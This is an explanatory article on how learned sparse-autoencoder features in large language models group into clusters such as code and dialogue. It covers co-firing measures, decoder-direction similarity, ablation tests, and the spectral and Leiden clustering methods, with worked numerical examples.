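# How the learned features of large language models group into functions such as code, language and dialogue

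## Features, and three things that grouping them can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its billions of numerical weights come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody can simply read off how it handles a line of Python or a line of dialogue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by breaking the model's internal activity into parts with recognisable meanings. Since 2023 much of the field has worked with parts called features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to appear on one kind of text, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. One model can yield thousands or millions of features, and some researchers report that they fall into larger groups. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found groups for code and mathematics, for short messages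 and dialogue, and for scientific papers in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Whether such groups are working parts of the model or a by-product of how researchers look for them depends on what "group" means, and people use the word for at least three claims.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. The MLP's units are the model's neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs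 and applies a simple function to it. The simplest version of this function, the ReLU, turns negative results into zero.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that because this last step acts on each unit separately, meanings are somewhat more likely to line up with individual units. Nothing similar favors the individual numbers in the residual stream, so the paper uses the word "neuron" only for units like those in the MLP.

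A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron would be hard to assign to a single group such as code or dialogue.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of activity across many units. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five directions in a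 plane, 72 degrees apart. If feature A and its neighbour B are both active at strength 1, a reading along A's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because B adds the cosine of 72 degrees. Errors of that size are tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the packing. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from a finished model. Bricken and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, and so, independently, did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds *x* by adding up one fixed vector for each feature that fired:

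$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature *i* fires, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and *b* is a constant offset. The full set of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary. If the decoder directions all have length 1, training looks for the dictionary that makes this quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term is the rebuilding error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its price.

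In an invented two-dimensional example with no offset, the activation is (4.2, 1.6). The dictionary holds a "Python code" feature with direction (1, 0) and an "error message" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), and all its other features stay at zero. If the Python feature fires at 3 and the error message feature at 2, their sum is exactly (4.2, 1.6), so the squared error is 0 and, with $\lambda = 1$, the total loss is 5. Using the Python feature alone, firing at 4.2, would leave a squared error of 2.56 and raise the loss to 6.76. The lowest possible loss is about 4.69, with the two features firing at only 2.69 and 1.69, because the penalty favors a slight undershoot. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study, count this shrinkage among the penalty's faults. Their alternative drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest feature activations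 and sets the rest to zero.

Real dictionaries have many more directions than the activation has dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a given token. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance, which may leave a good deal out. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Any grouping of features therefore includes only those that a particular SAE learned.

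### The first maps

Researchers saw signs of grouping almost as soon as they plotted their dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues combined the decoder directions of three dictionaries for the same one-layer model, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, and plotted them with UMAP, an algorithm that projects high-dimensional data onto a plane and is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The plot showed tight clusters, including one for Arabic script and one for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. Similar features also had small angles between their decoder directions in the original space, so the clusters were not just a product of the projection. The number of features in a cluster depended partly on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues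 call this feature splitting.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives richer maps of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further off, and tourist spots elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature splits into distinct clusters, with legal and social immunity well apart from the medical clusters. But around a feature for inner conflict, the themes change from one area to the next without separating cleanly. A clustering algorithm set to find three groups will return three in either neighbourhood.

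The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored artificial features in very few dimensions. Unrelated features spread out into opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons, which kept interference low. Features that tend to occur together took perpendicular directions when there was room, lay side by side when there wasn't, and merged when space was tighter still. Many researchers had expected the directions in a dictionary to all be nearly perpendicular, based on the result for unrelated features.

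Bricken and colleagues suspected that real features cluster because features on one topic both occur together and push the model towards similar next tokens, which had no equivalent in the toy networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that co-occurrence can be enough. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same chunk, so if their directions overlap, the interference is useful because the presence of one word helps to rebuild the other. With 200 dimensions to store the words in, the word directions formed clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that is also common in language models. The clusters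 formed even though the autoencoder's only task was to rebuild its input, so it had no separate tasks for separate parts to specialise in.

### Three claims in one word

Somebody who calls a group of features a "module" may be making any of these claims about it:

- its members fire on the same text;
- its members point in similar directions;
- removing its members harms one kind of behaviour and spares others.

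Whether the features in a group fire on the same text depends on the length of text being compared. In the middle dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one base64 feature fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They would rarely appear to fire together if counted token by token, but they do when counted over whole passages. Comparing longer passages makes more sense for groups as broad as "code" or "dialogue", but that choice affects the result.

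Similarity of direction is easier to define. It is usually measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors that features add to the activation, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes a feature's encoder, which determines which tokens activate it, from its decoder direction, which determines which output tokens it makes more likely. Two features can therefore be active together and still point in unrelated directions. Elhage and colleagues produced an extreme case in a toy network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features. The features in each set were always active or inactive together, and the network placed them almost exactly at right angles to one another.

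Testing the claim about removal requires an experiment on the running model. The basic method is ablation, in which a researcher sets a feature's activation to zero while the model processes a text and measures how the output changes. To test a supposed code group, a researcher would ablate all its features and compare the damage on code with the damage on other text, for example dialogue. Similar damage on both would give no evidence that the group specialises in code. Because each ablation requires a run of the model, researchers often first estimate the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution. In the worked cases of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the ablation effects.

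One of those cases shows how much a feature's activation can differ from its effect on the output. In the prompt, John says that he wants to be alone right now, and the text breaks off after "John feels". The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "sad" over "happy" and ranked the active features by how much ablating them changed that preference. A feature for wanting time to oneself came first and a feature for sadness second. The researchers also ranked features by average activation, leaving out those that fire on the marker at the start of the text. Wanting to be alone still came first, but it was followed by a feature for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". All four features fire on the same short sentence, so a grouping based on shared firing would put them together, but the ablations attribute most of the preference for "sad" to only two of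 them.

That example is a single hand-picked prompt. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests features much more broadly, drawing on dictionaries with a total of 3.9 million features across six models. Cho and colleagues selected features that fire on a single vocabulary item and ablated them. In most conditions, this made the model less likely to predict that item. But with one family of dictionaries, LlamaScope, the item returned to within twice its former rank in the model's predictions 96 to 98% of the time, so even a feature that fires reliably on a word may have little effect on whether the model predicts it. Ablating features from GemmaScope, the collection that includes Li and colleagues' dictionaries, had a larger effect. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each family was trained. If so, how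 important a feature appears can depend on how its dictionary was trained.

A group's effect has to be measured by deleting all of its features together. If several features can substitute for one another, deleting any one of them may have no effect even when deleting all of them has a large one.

When a feature fires is some guide to its effect. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random starting points and matched their features by when they fired. The matched features mostly helped to predict the same tokens. But a feature in a one-layer model acts on the output almost directly, whereas later layers in a deep model can amplify, redirect or cancel what it adds. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which changing a feature altered behaviour in ways that the texts activating it gave no reason to expect.

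So each claim about a feature group needs a different test. Co-firing statistics can show that the features in a code group fire on the same documents. Comparing their decoder directions can show that they also lie close together. Only an intervention such as ablation can show that they are necessary for the model to process code but not conversation.

The comparison with brains can make it easy to confuse features that lie close together in activation space with features that occupy one physical part of the model. Li and colleagues call their groups "lobes" and mention Broca's area, which is involved in producing speech, the auditory cortex and the amygdala, though they describe these analogies as playful and imprecise. A brain region is a piece of tissue, and an injury there damages whatever cells it contains. A direction in activation space usually runs across many of the residual stream's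 numbers, and all the features active on a token add into the same vector. If someone rotated the axes of that space and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before, although every number in the vector would have a new meaning. The rotation would preserve the angles between features, so it still makes sense to say that two of them lie close together. But no part of the model holds only the code features, so to "lesion" them a researcher has to subtract their contributions from a vector that also carries everything else.

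## Measuring which features belong together

To sort features into groups, researchers first compute an affinity for every pair of features, a number that measures how closely the two are related. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so nobody checks the affinities by hand. The clustering algorithm then groups the features using only these affinities. Computing them involves several choices, some of which matter more than the choice of algorithm.

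### Layer, dictionary and corpus

Features early in a model often correspond to single tokens, because the residual stream there has changed little from the input. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features that fire together in Gemma-2-2B and in GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model from OpenAI. In the earliest layer of GPT-2 Small, they found a group with one feature for each day of the week. In layer 8, they found a group of five features for different uses of "how", such as asking a question ("how did you guys meet?") and expressing a degree ("how difficult this issue is"). The middle of a model is probably a better place to start looking for groups as broad as code or dialogue, and Li and colleagues started there.

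Measurements of how strongly a model's features group together also depend on the size of the dictionary. Clarke and colleagues compared seven dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 49,152 features. The larger the dictionary, the less often any two of its features fired together, and the smaller the groups became. This may be because features in a larger dictionary are more specialised.

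How related two features look from their co-firing also depends on the mix of texts in the corpus. Suppose that a feature for loops and a feature for error handling each fire in half of all blocks of code, independently of one another, and never fire on anything else. If a tenth of the blocks in a corpus are code, each feature fires in 5% of blocks. By chance they would fire together in 0.25% of blocks, but they do so in 2.5%, ten times as often, so they look closely related. If the whole corpus is code, each fires in 50% of blocks and they fire together in 25%, exactly the rate expected by chance, so the same two features look unrelated. A corpus of very different documents therefore tends to produce groups that match the types of document.

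Even the formatting of the text can make unrelated features look related. When Clarke and colleagues first ran their method on Gemma-2-2B, they found that features co-fired strongly on the special marker at the start of each text, so they ignored activations on all special markers.

### When two features count as firing together

A feature's activation is a number, so all the co-firing measures below use a threshold to decide whether the feature is firing. Li and colleagues count a feature as firing if its activation is above 1, while Clarke and colleagues use 1.5 for GPT-2 Small, to reduce noise. The thresholds aren't directly comparable because the scale of the activations depends on the model and the SAE.

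Any threshold that counts features only as on or off discards information about how strongly they fire, so it can treat phrases with different meanings as identical. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Clarke and colleagues found one feature for "some of" and another for "all of" that fire together on phrases in between. The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and is more likely to be "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger.

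The most important choice is probably how much text counts as "together". If two features have to fire on the same token, they must both describe something about that one position, such as the word itself, its grammatical role or the phrase it belongs to. That is why Clarke and colleagues, who counted token by token, found groups about things like weekdays and "some of". Li and colleagues instead count two features as co-firing if both fire anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens, perhaps a couple of hundred words of English. Pairs that rarely share a token, like the base64 features for letters and for digits, can then count as related. Block counts mainly pick up the topic and type of document, because these mostly stay the same within a block while grammar and phrasing change many times.

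These two studies are useful to compare because both looked at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 16,000 features. Counting by token gave groups for phrases, and counting by block gave groups for code, dialogue and scientific papers. This difference may not be due only to the unit of counting, because the studies also used different measures of affinity and different ways of forming the groups, and Clarke and colleagues searched for interpretable examples among groups of only five to seven features.

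*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% stood for a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could account for, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE trained on single tokens. Longer stretches of text seem to favour meaning over wording. The support is indirect because Wang and colleagues changed the features themselves, whereas Li and colleagues used ordinary token-level features and changed only how to count them.

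Wang and colleagues also measured how far a feature's firing persists through a document. They took the probability that it fires in two neighbouring chunks of the same document and subtracted the probability for chunks of the same lengths shuffled across documents. Anyone choosing a block length could use a similar comparison to separate features that track the document from those that track only the sentence.

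Long blocks have a less obvious side effect, which is that they make features look common. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, scattered at random, the chance that it fires at least once in 256 tokens is

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$$

Even a feature that fires on one token in a thousand would appear in 23% of blocks if it fired at random. Real features fire in bursts, so the true figures will be lower, but two fairly common features will still share many blocks even if they are unrelated. Whether this matters depends on the co-occurrence measure.

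### Five ways to score co-firing

For any pair of features, sort the blocks into four piles. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both features fire, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers in which only one or only the other does, and $n_{00}$ the number in which neither does. The total is $n$. Li and colleagues tried five measures, all of which need only these counts:

- Simple matching is the share of blocks on which the two features agree, whether by both firing or by both staying silent: $(n_{11} + n_{00})/n$.
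- Jaccard similarity takes the blocks in which at least one feature fires and asks in what share of them both do: $n_{11}/(n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01})$.
- The Dice coefficient is similar but counts the shared blocks twice: $2n_{11}/(2n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01})$.
- The overlap coefficient divides the shared blocks by the number of blocks in which the rarer feature fires: $n_{11}/(n_{11} + \min(n_{10}, n_{01}))$.
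- The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Suppose two features each fire in 200 of 1,000 blocks, and 120 of those blocks are the same. Each feature then fires without the other in 80 blocks, and neither fires in 720. Jaccard similarity is 120/280, or 0.43, and simple matching is 840/1,000, or 0.84. For phi, the numerator is 120 × 720 − 80 × 80 = 80,000 and the denominator is 160,000, which gives 0.50. All three measures correctly suggest a relationship, since the features would be expected to fire together in only 40 blocks if they fired independently.

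The measures come apart on other pairs:

| Blocks in which each feature fires | Together | Expected by chance | Simple matching | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 120 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 800 and 800 | 640 | 640 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10 and 800 | 8 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0 |
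| 10 and 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The two features that fire in 800 blocks each are independent and share 640 blocks only because both are common. Yet their Jaccard similarity is 0.67, higher than the 0.43 of the related pair. Dice and overlap have the same problem. Simple matching does worst with rare features. Two features that fire in 10 blocks each and never fire together get 0.98, the highest simple matching score in the table, because neither fires in 980 blocks. Most features in a large dictionary are rare on any given token, so nearly every pair would get a simple matching score close to 1 if counted by token.

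Phi is zero for independent features, however common they are. Its numerator is $n$ times the difference between the number of shared blocks and the number expected by chance, and that difference is zero when the features are independent.

Ecologists face the same problem when they test whether two species tend to live in the same places. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, show that the Jaccard, Dice and overlap measures all depend on how widespread the species are, and argue that this makes the measures uninterpretable. They reanalysed published datasets with their own index, which doesn't have this dependence, and reached very different biological conclusions.

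One way to correct Jaccard similarity is to compare it with the value expected by chance, but that value isn't fixed either. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* points out that the standard null model gives an expected value of 0.33 for unrelated species, which is right only if each species is present at half of all sites. Two independent features that each fire in a fraction *p* of blocks have an expected Jaccard similarity of about *p*/(2 − *p*). If each fires on 1% of tokens, the expected similarity is 0.005 when counting by token but 0.86 when counting by blocks of 256 tokens, even though the relationship between the features is the same.

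This makes Clarke and colleagues' use of Jaccard easier to defend than it would be for long blocks. They chose it because a few features fire on very many tokens and would otherwise appear related to everything. Jaccard handles that case well, as in the example of the two features that fire in 10 and 800 blocks. Two very common features would still score too high, but few features are that common when counting by token.

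Phi has a weakness too, because it can give a low score to related features when one is much rarer than the other. In the last row of the table, the rare feature fires only in blocks where the common one does, as a feature for one Python keyword might do with a general code feature. Phi is only 0.20, the highest value possible with these frequencies, because it reaches 1 only when two features fire in exactly the same blocks. Grouping by phi will therefore tend to favour features that are about equally common, and may miss a specialised feature that belongs under a general one. The overlap coefficient gives this pair a score of 1.00, but it also gives 0.80 to the rare feature and an unrelated common one.

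Phi still seems to me the safest of the five for finding broad groups, because frequency alone can't produce a score well above zero.

### Correcting for popularity

Another way to deal with frequency is to calculate how many shared blocks chance would produce and measure how far the real count exceeds that number. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* gives tests for whether two species' Jaccard similarity is higher than it would be if they occurred independently. A simpler version is the z-score, which is the real count minus the count expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of the chance count.

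In the example where two features each fire in 200 blocks and fire together in 120, the expected count is 40. If each feature's 200 blocks were chosen at random, the standard deviation would be about 5.1, so the z-score is (120 − 40)/5.1, or roughly 16. For the independent pair with 640 shared blocks, the z-score is zero.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) links neurons that matter for the same predictions. It uses a z-score because neurons that are important everywhere would otherwise be linked to everything. It keeps a link only if the z-score is at least 8 and the two neurons appear together at least five times.

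The minimum count keeps chance overlaps from producing high scores. If two neurons are each important on 100 of the study's ten million prompts, the expected number of shared prompts is 0.001, so a single shared prompt would give a z-score of about 32.

With the standard deviation calculated as above, the z-score is phi multiplied by $\sqrt{n-1}$. For a fixed number of blocks, both measures therefore rank the pairs in the same order. But the z-score grows with the amount of data even when phi stays the same. With 10,000 blocks in the same proportions, phi would still be 0.50, while the z-score would rise from 16 to 50. A high z-score is good evidence that a relationship isn't due to chance, but the relationship may still be very weak. With ten million observations, for example, a z-score of 8 corresponds to a phi of only about 0.0025.

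### Direction and context

Co-firing isn't the only basis for an affinity. The main alternative is the cosine similarity between decoder directions. If the directions have length 1, this is their dot product:

$$A_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$$

Comparing features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions requires no corpus, firing threshold or block length, because those directions are fixed once the SAE is trained. The cosine between two random directions serves as a baseline, and in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream it is typically within a few hundredths of zero.

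Cosine similarity and co-firing often agree. Li and colleagues found that features with more similar directions also tend to have higher phi coefficients, though this tendency is weaker in the first layer than in layer 12. Clarke and colleagues found an exception in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. They fitted a direction that picks out number words from "one" to "ten", and looked for the features closest to it. The closest was a feature for the word "one", but it rarely fired with the other number features and was missing from their co-firing group. Grouping by direction would probably have put it with the others.

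A third kind of affinity compares the tokens that surround a feature's activations. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tried this on 2,048 features from one dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they drew a graph of the 30 tokens that appear most often near its strong activations, linking any two that appear near each other often enough. Two features count as similar if their graphs have a similar structure.

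They compared the graphs using an adapted version of the Weisfeiler-Lehman method, which repeatedly updates each node's label using the labels of its neighbours. Each label starts as a measure of how often a token occurs with the others, regardless of which token it is. Two features can therefore be similar without sharing any tokens.

The researchers divided the features into ten groups and compared the result with groupings based on two simpler affinities, decoder cosine and the similarity of plain token counts. They labelled each feature by the characters in its top tokens, for example as symbolic (mostly punctuation and digits) or alphabetic, and calculated purity, the share of features whose label matches the majority in their group. Overall purity was 0.760 for the graphs, 0.754 for decoder cosine and 0.854 for token counts. The graphs produced one group with an alphabetic majority,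 with a purity of 0.516. Decoder cosine produced no such group, so its alphabetic purity was zero, while that of token counts was 0.749.

The overall scores make the graphs look better than they are. If every group has a symbolic majority, overall purity equals the proportion of symbolic features in the sample, which appears to be 0.754. Sorting the features into ten large groups at random would give about the same score. The graphs improve on it by 0.006, or about a dozen features out of 2,048. Token counts score much higher, but the comparison unfairly favors them because the labels come from the same lists of top tokens.

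The graph groups and the decoder cosine groups agree hardly more than they would by chance. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.002. At least in this dictionary, features that appear in similarly structured contexts don't seem especially likely to point in similar directions.

Little more can be concluded from this, because Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues tested one layer of one small model on about 79,000 tokens of text generated from templates, including code, web addresses and short passages in several languages. The groups barely changed when they repeated the analysis on Python code, but that code also came from templates.

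## Dividing features into groups and choosing how many

Once researchers have an affinity for every pair of features, they can treat the dictionary as a graph in which each feature is a node and the affinity between two features is the weight of their link. Grouping the features means cutting the graph so that links inside a piece are strong and links between pieces are weak. Li and colleagues did this with spectral clustering, which takes the number of groups as an input (they chose two and then three). Shilov and colleagues ran the Leiden algorithm on their graph of neurons. It takes a threshold for how closely the members of a group must be related, which determines the number of groups.

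### Spectral clustering

The basic version has five steps, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*:

1. Write the affinities into a square table *W*, where $w_{ij}$ is the affinity between features *i* and *j*.
2. Add up each row. The total is the feature's degree, $d_i$.
3. Compute the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where *D* has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
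4. Find the *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues, where *k* is the number of groups wanted. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each feature, that *L* only multiplies by a constant. That constant is its eigenvalue.
5. Use each feature's *k* numbers as coordinates and run k-means on the resulting points. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

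The fourth step works because of an identity that holds for any list of numbers *f*:

$$f^{\top} L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The sum is small when features with a high affinity have similar numbers. For an eigenvector of length 1, the sum equals its eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give related features similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. In a connected graph, its eigenvector gives all features the same number, so it cannot be used to separate them into groups.

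Take four features, for loops, error handling, greetings and farewells. The affinity is 0.9 within the code pair and within the conversation pair, and 0.1 between any code feature and any conversation feature. Every degree is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.9 & -0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.9 & 1.1 & -0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & -0.1 & 1.1 & -0.9 \\ -0.1 & -0.1 & -0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

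The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2 and 2. The second eigenvector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which separates the code features from the conversation features. Its eigenvalue is low because only the four weak links join features with different values, and each adds 0.1 to the sum. An eigenvector that separates loops from error handling gives different values to two features joined by a link of 0.9, which is why its eigenvalue is 2. With *k* = 2, both code features are at the point (0.5, 0.5) and both conversation features are at (0.5, −0.5), so k-means separates the two groups easily.

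Now suppose that all the affinities are 0.9, so the features have no group structure. The eigenvalues become 0, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.6. *Graph Signal Processing* (2019) gives the rule that if every node is linked to every other with weight 1, all the eigenvalues except the first equal the number of nodes. With four nodes and weights of 0.9, they equal 4 × 0.9. Any list of numbers that adds up to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.6, so the second eigenvector depends on how the software is implemented. It could pair loops with error handling or with farewells. K-means still returns two groups if asked for two, and their labels look as definite as in the first example. The difference is visible only in the eigenvalues.

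Real features also differ widely in degree. In that case, von Luxburg recommends a normalised Laplacian such as $I - D^{-1}W$, which divides each feature's affinities by its degree. The unnormalised version can split off a single feature as its own group. In the four-feature example, normalising only divides every eigenvalue by 1.1, because the degrees are all equal.

### Negative and weak affinities

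Phi is negative when two features share fewer blocks than expected by chance, but spectral clustering assumes weights of zero or more. Negative weights can make a feature's degree (the sum of its weights) zero or negative, which is a problem because the normalised Laplacian divides by the degree.

The simplest solution is to replace negative values with zero. This treats features that fire together less often than chance as if they were unrelated, which probably does little harm, since neither kind of pair should be grouped. Taking absolute values would be a mistake, because it would group features that rarely fire on the same text.

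Another solution is to rescale phi to (φ + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, but this gives every unrelated pair an affinity of 0.5. Suppose a feature in a dictionary of 16,384 has a phi of 0.3 with 100 others and of 0 with the rest. Without rescaling, those 100 features contribute all of its degree, but after rescaling they contribute only 65 out of about 8,200, or less than 1%.

Rescaling can also change the number of groups inferred from the eigenvalues. If phi is 0.9 within the two pairs and −0.1 between them, replacing the negative values with zero gives eigenvalues of 0, 0, 1.8 and 1.8, a clear sign of two groups. Rescaling instead gives 0, 1.8, 2.8 and 2.8. The largest jump comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group.

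Researchers also have to decide how to treat weak positive affinities, because sampling noise alone gives many unrelated pairs a phi slightly above zero. One option is to keep only each feature's links to its nearest neighbours. If they keep too few, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, which the clustering may return as groups. Von Luxburg warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to such choices, and knew of no systematic study of their effects.

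### Leiden and the Constant Potts Model

The Leiden algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest score on a formula that the researcher chooses. Shilov and colleagues chose the Constant Potts Model, or CPM, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) introduced in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. In its current form the score is

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2} \right]$$

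Here $e_c$ is the total weight of the links inside group *c*, and $n_c$ is its number of members. The fraction is the number of pairs inside the group. Each pair adds its affinity minus γ, the resolution parameter, to the score.

This cost makes γ a threshold. Suppose two groups have $n_r$ and $n_s$ members, and the links between them have a total weight of $e_{rs}$. Merging them puts $n_r n_s$ more pairs inside a group, so the score changes by $e_{rs} - \gamma n_r n_s$. It rises only if

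$$\frac{e_{rs}}{n_r n_s} > \gamma$$

The left-hand side is the average affinity between the members of the two groups, also called the density of the links between them. The groups should merge if this density is above γ and stay apart if it is below.

With γ = 0.5, the two four-feature graphs get these scores:

| Grouping | Two related pairs | Affinity 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | −0.8 | 2.4 |
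| Two pairs | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four single features | 0 | 0 |

With any γ between 0.1 and 0.9, CPM finds the pairs in the first graph and keeps the second graph whole. Above 0.9, both graphs break into single features. The 2011 paper by Traag and colleagues proves that when all the nodes in a graph are equally linked, CPM either keeps the graph whole or breaks it into single nodes, so it can't split such a graph in two as spectral clustering does. But affinities measured on real text are never exactly equal, so a γ close to their typical value could still produce groups from noise.

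The meaning of a γ value depends on the affinity. With phi, useful values of γ are below 1, but Shilov and colleagues link neurons by z-scores and use γ values from 32 to 1,024. If their z-scores relate to phi as described earlier, an average z-score of 256 inside a community corresponds to an average phi of only about 0.08.

*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) describes the algorithm. The algorithm starts with every node in its own group, goes through the nodes in random order, and moves each to whichever group raises the score most. It revisits a node only when a neighbour has moved. A refinement step then breaks each group into single nodes and merges them again within the group, choosing at random among the mergers that raise the score and favouring larger gains. The algorithm then treats each refined piece as one node and repeats the procedure on this smaller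 graph until the score stops rising.

Leiden's refinement step corrects a fault in the older Louvain algorithm. In Louvain, a node that connects two halves of a group can move to another group, and the halves may keep the same label with no link between them. In experiments by Traag, Waltman and van Eck, up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected groups, but it makes random choices, so two runs on the same graph can return different groups.

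### One group or several

Both methods normally produce a hard partition, in which every feature belongs to exactly one group. A feature for closing brackets might fire on code, equations and ordinary prose, but a hard partition puts it in only one group. CPM can leave a feature on its own if its average affinity to every group is below γ, whereas spectral clustering has to assign even features that are barely related to any others. An overlapping method would let the bracket feature belong to several groups, or give it a degree of membership in each. That is probably closer to how such a feature behaves, but it makes the groups harder to count, compare and test.

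Shilov and colleagues raise the same concern about neurons. A hard partition can separate neurons that work together, or assign a shared neuron to only one of the groups that use it. As a partial remedy, they run Leiden with several values of γ and pool the results, so that a neuron can appear in more than one community. They tried 14 values, from 0.25 to 2,048, and counted the new prompts for which at least one community passed their causal tests. The best single value, 256, covered 5.74% of prompts. The best six together covered 10.28%, and all 14 covered 10.37%.

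Pooling across resolutions nearly doubled the coverage, which suggests that no single resolution suits every group. Some of this gain may simply come from testing more communities, which gives more of them a chance to pass. Even so, using a single resolution would have left out many groups that measurably affected the model's predictions.

### How many groups?

In spectral clustering, researchers usually choose the number of groups by listing the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looking for a jump, called the eigenvalue gap. In the example with two related pairs, the largest jump is from 0.4 to 2, after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups. When all the affinities are 0.9, the only jump comes after the first eigenvalue, which correctly suggests one group.

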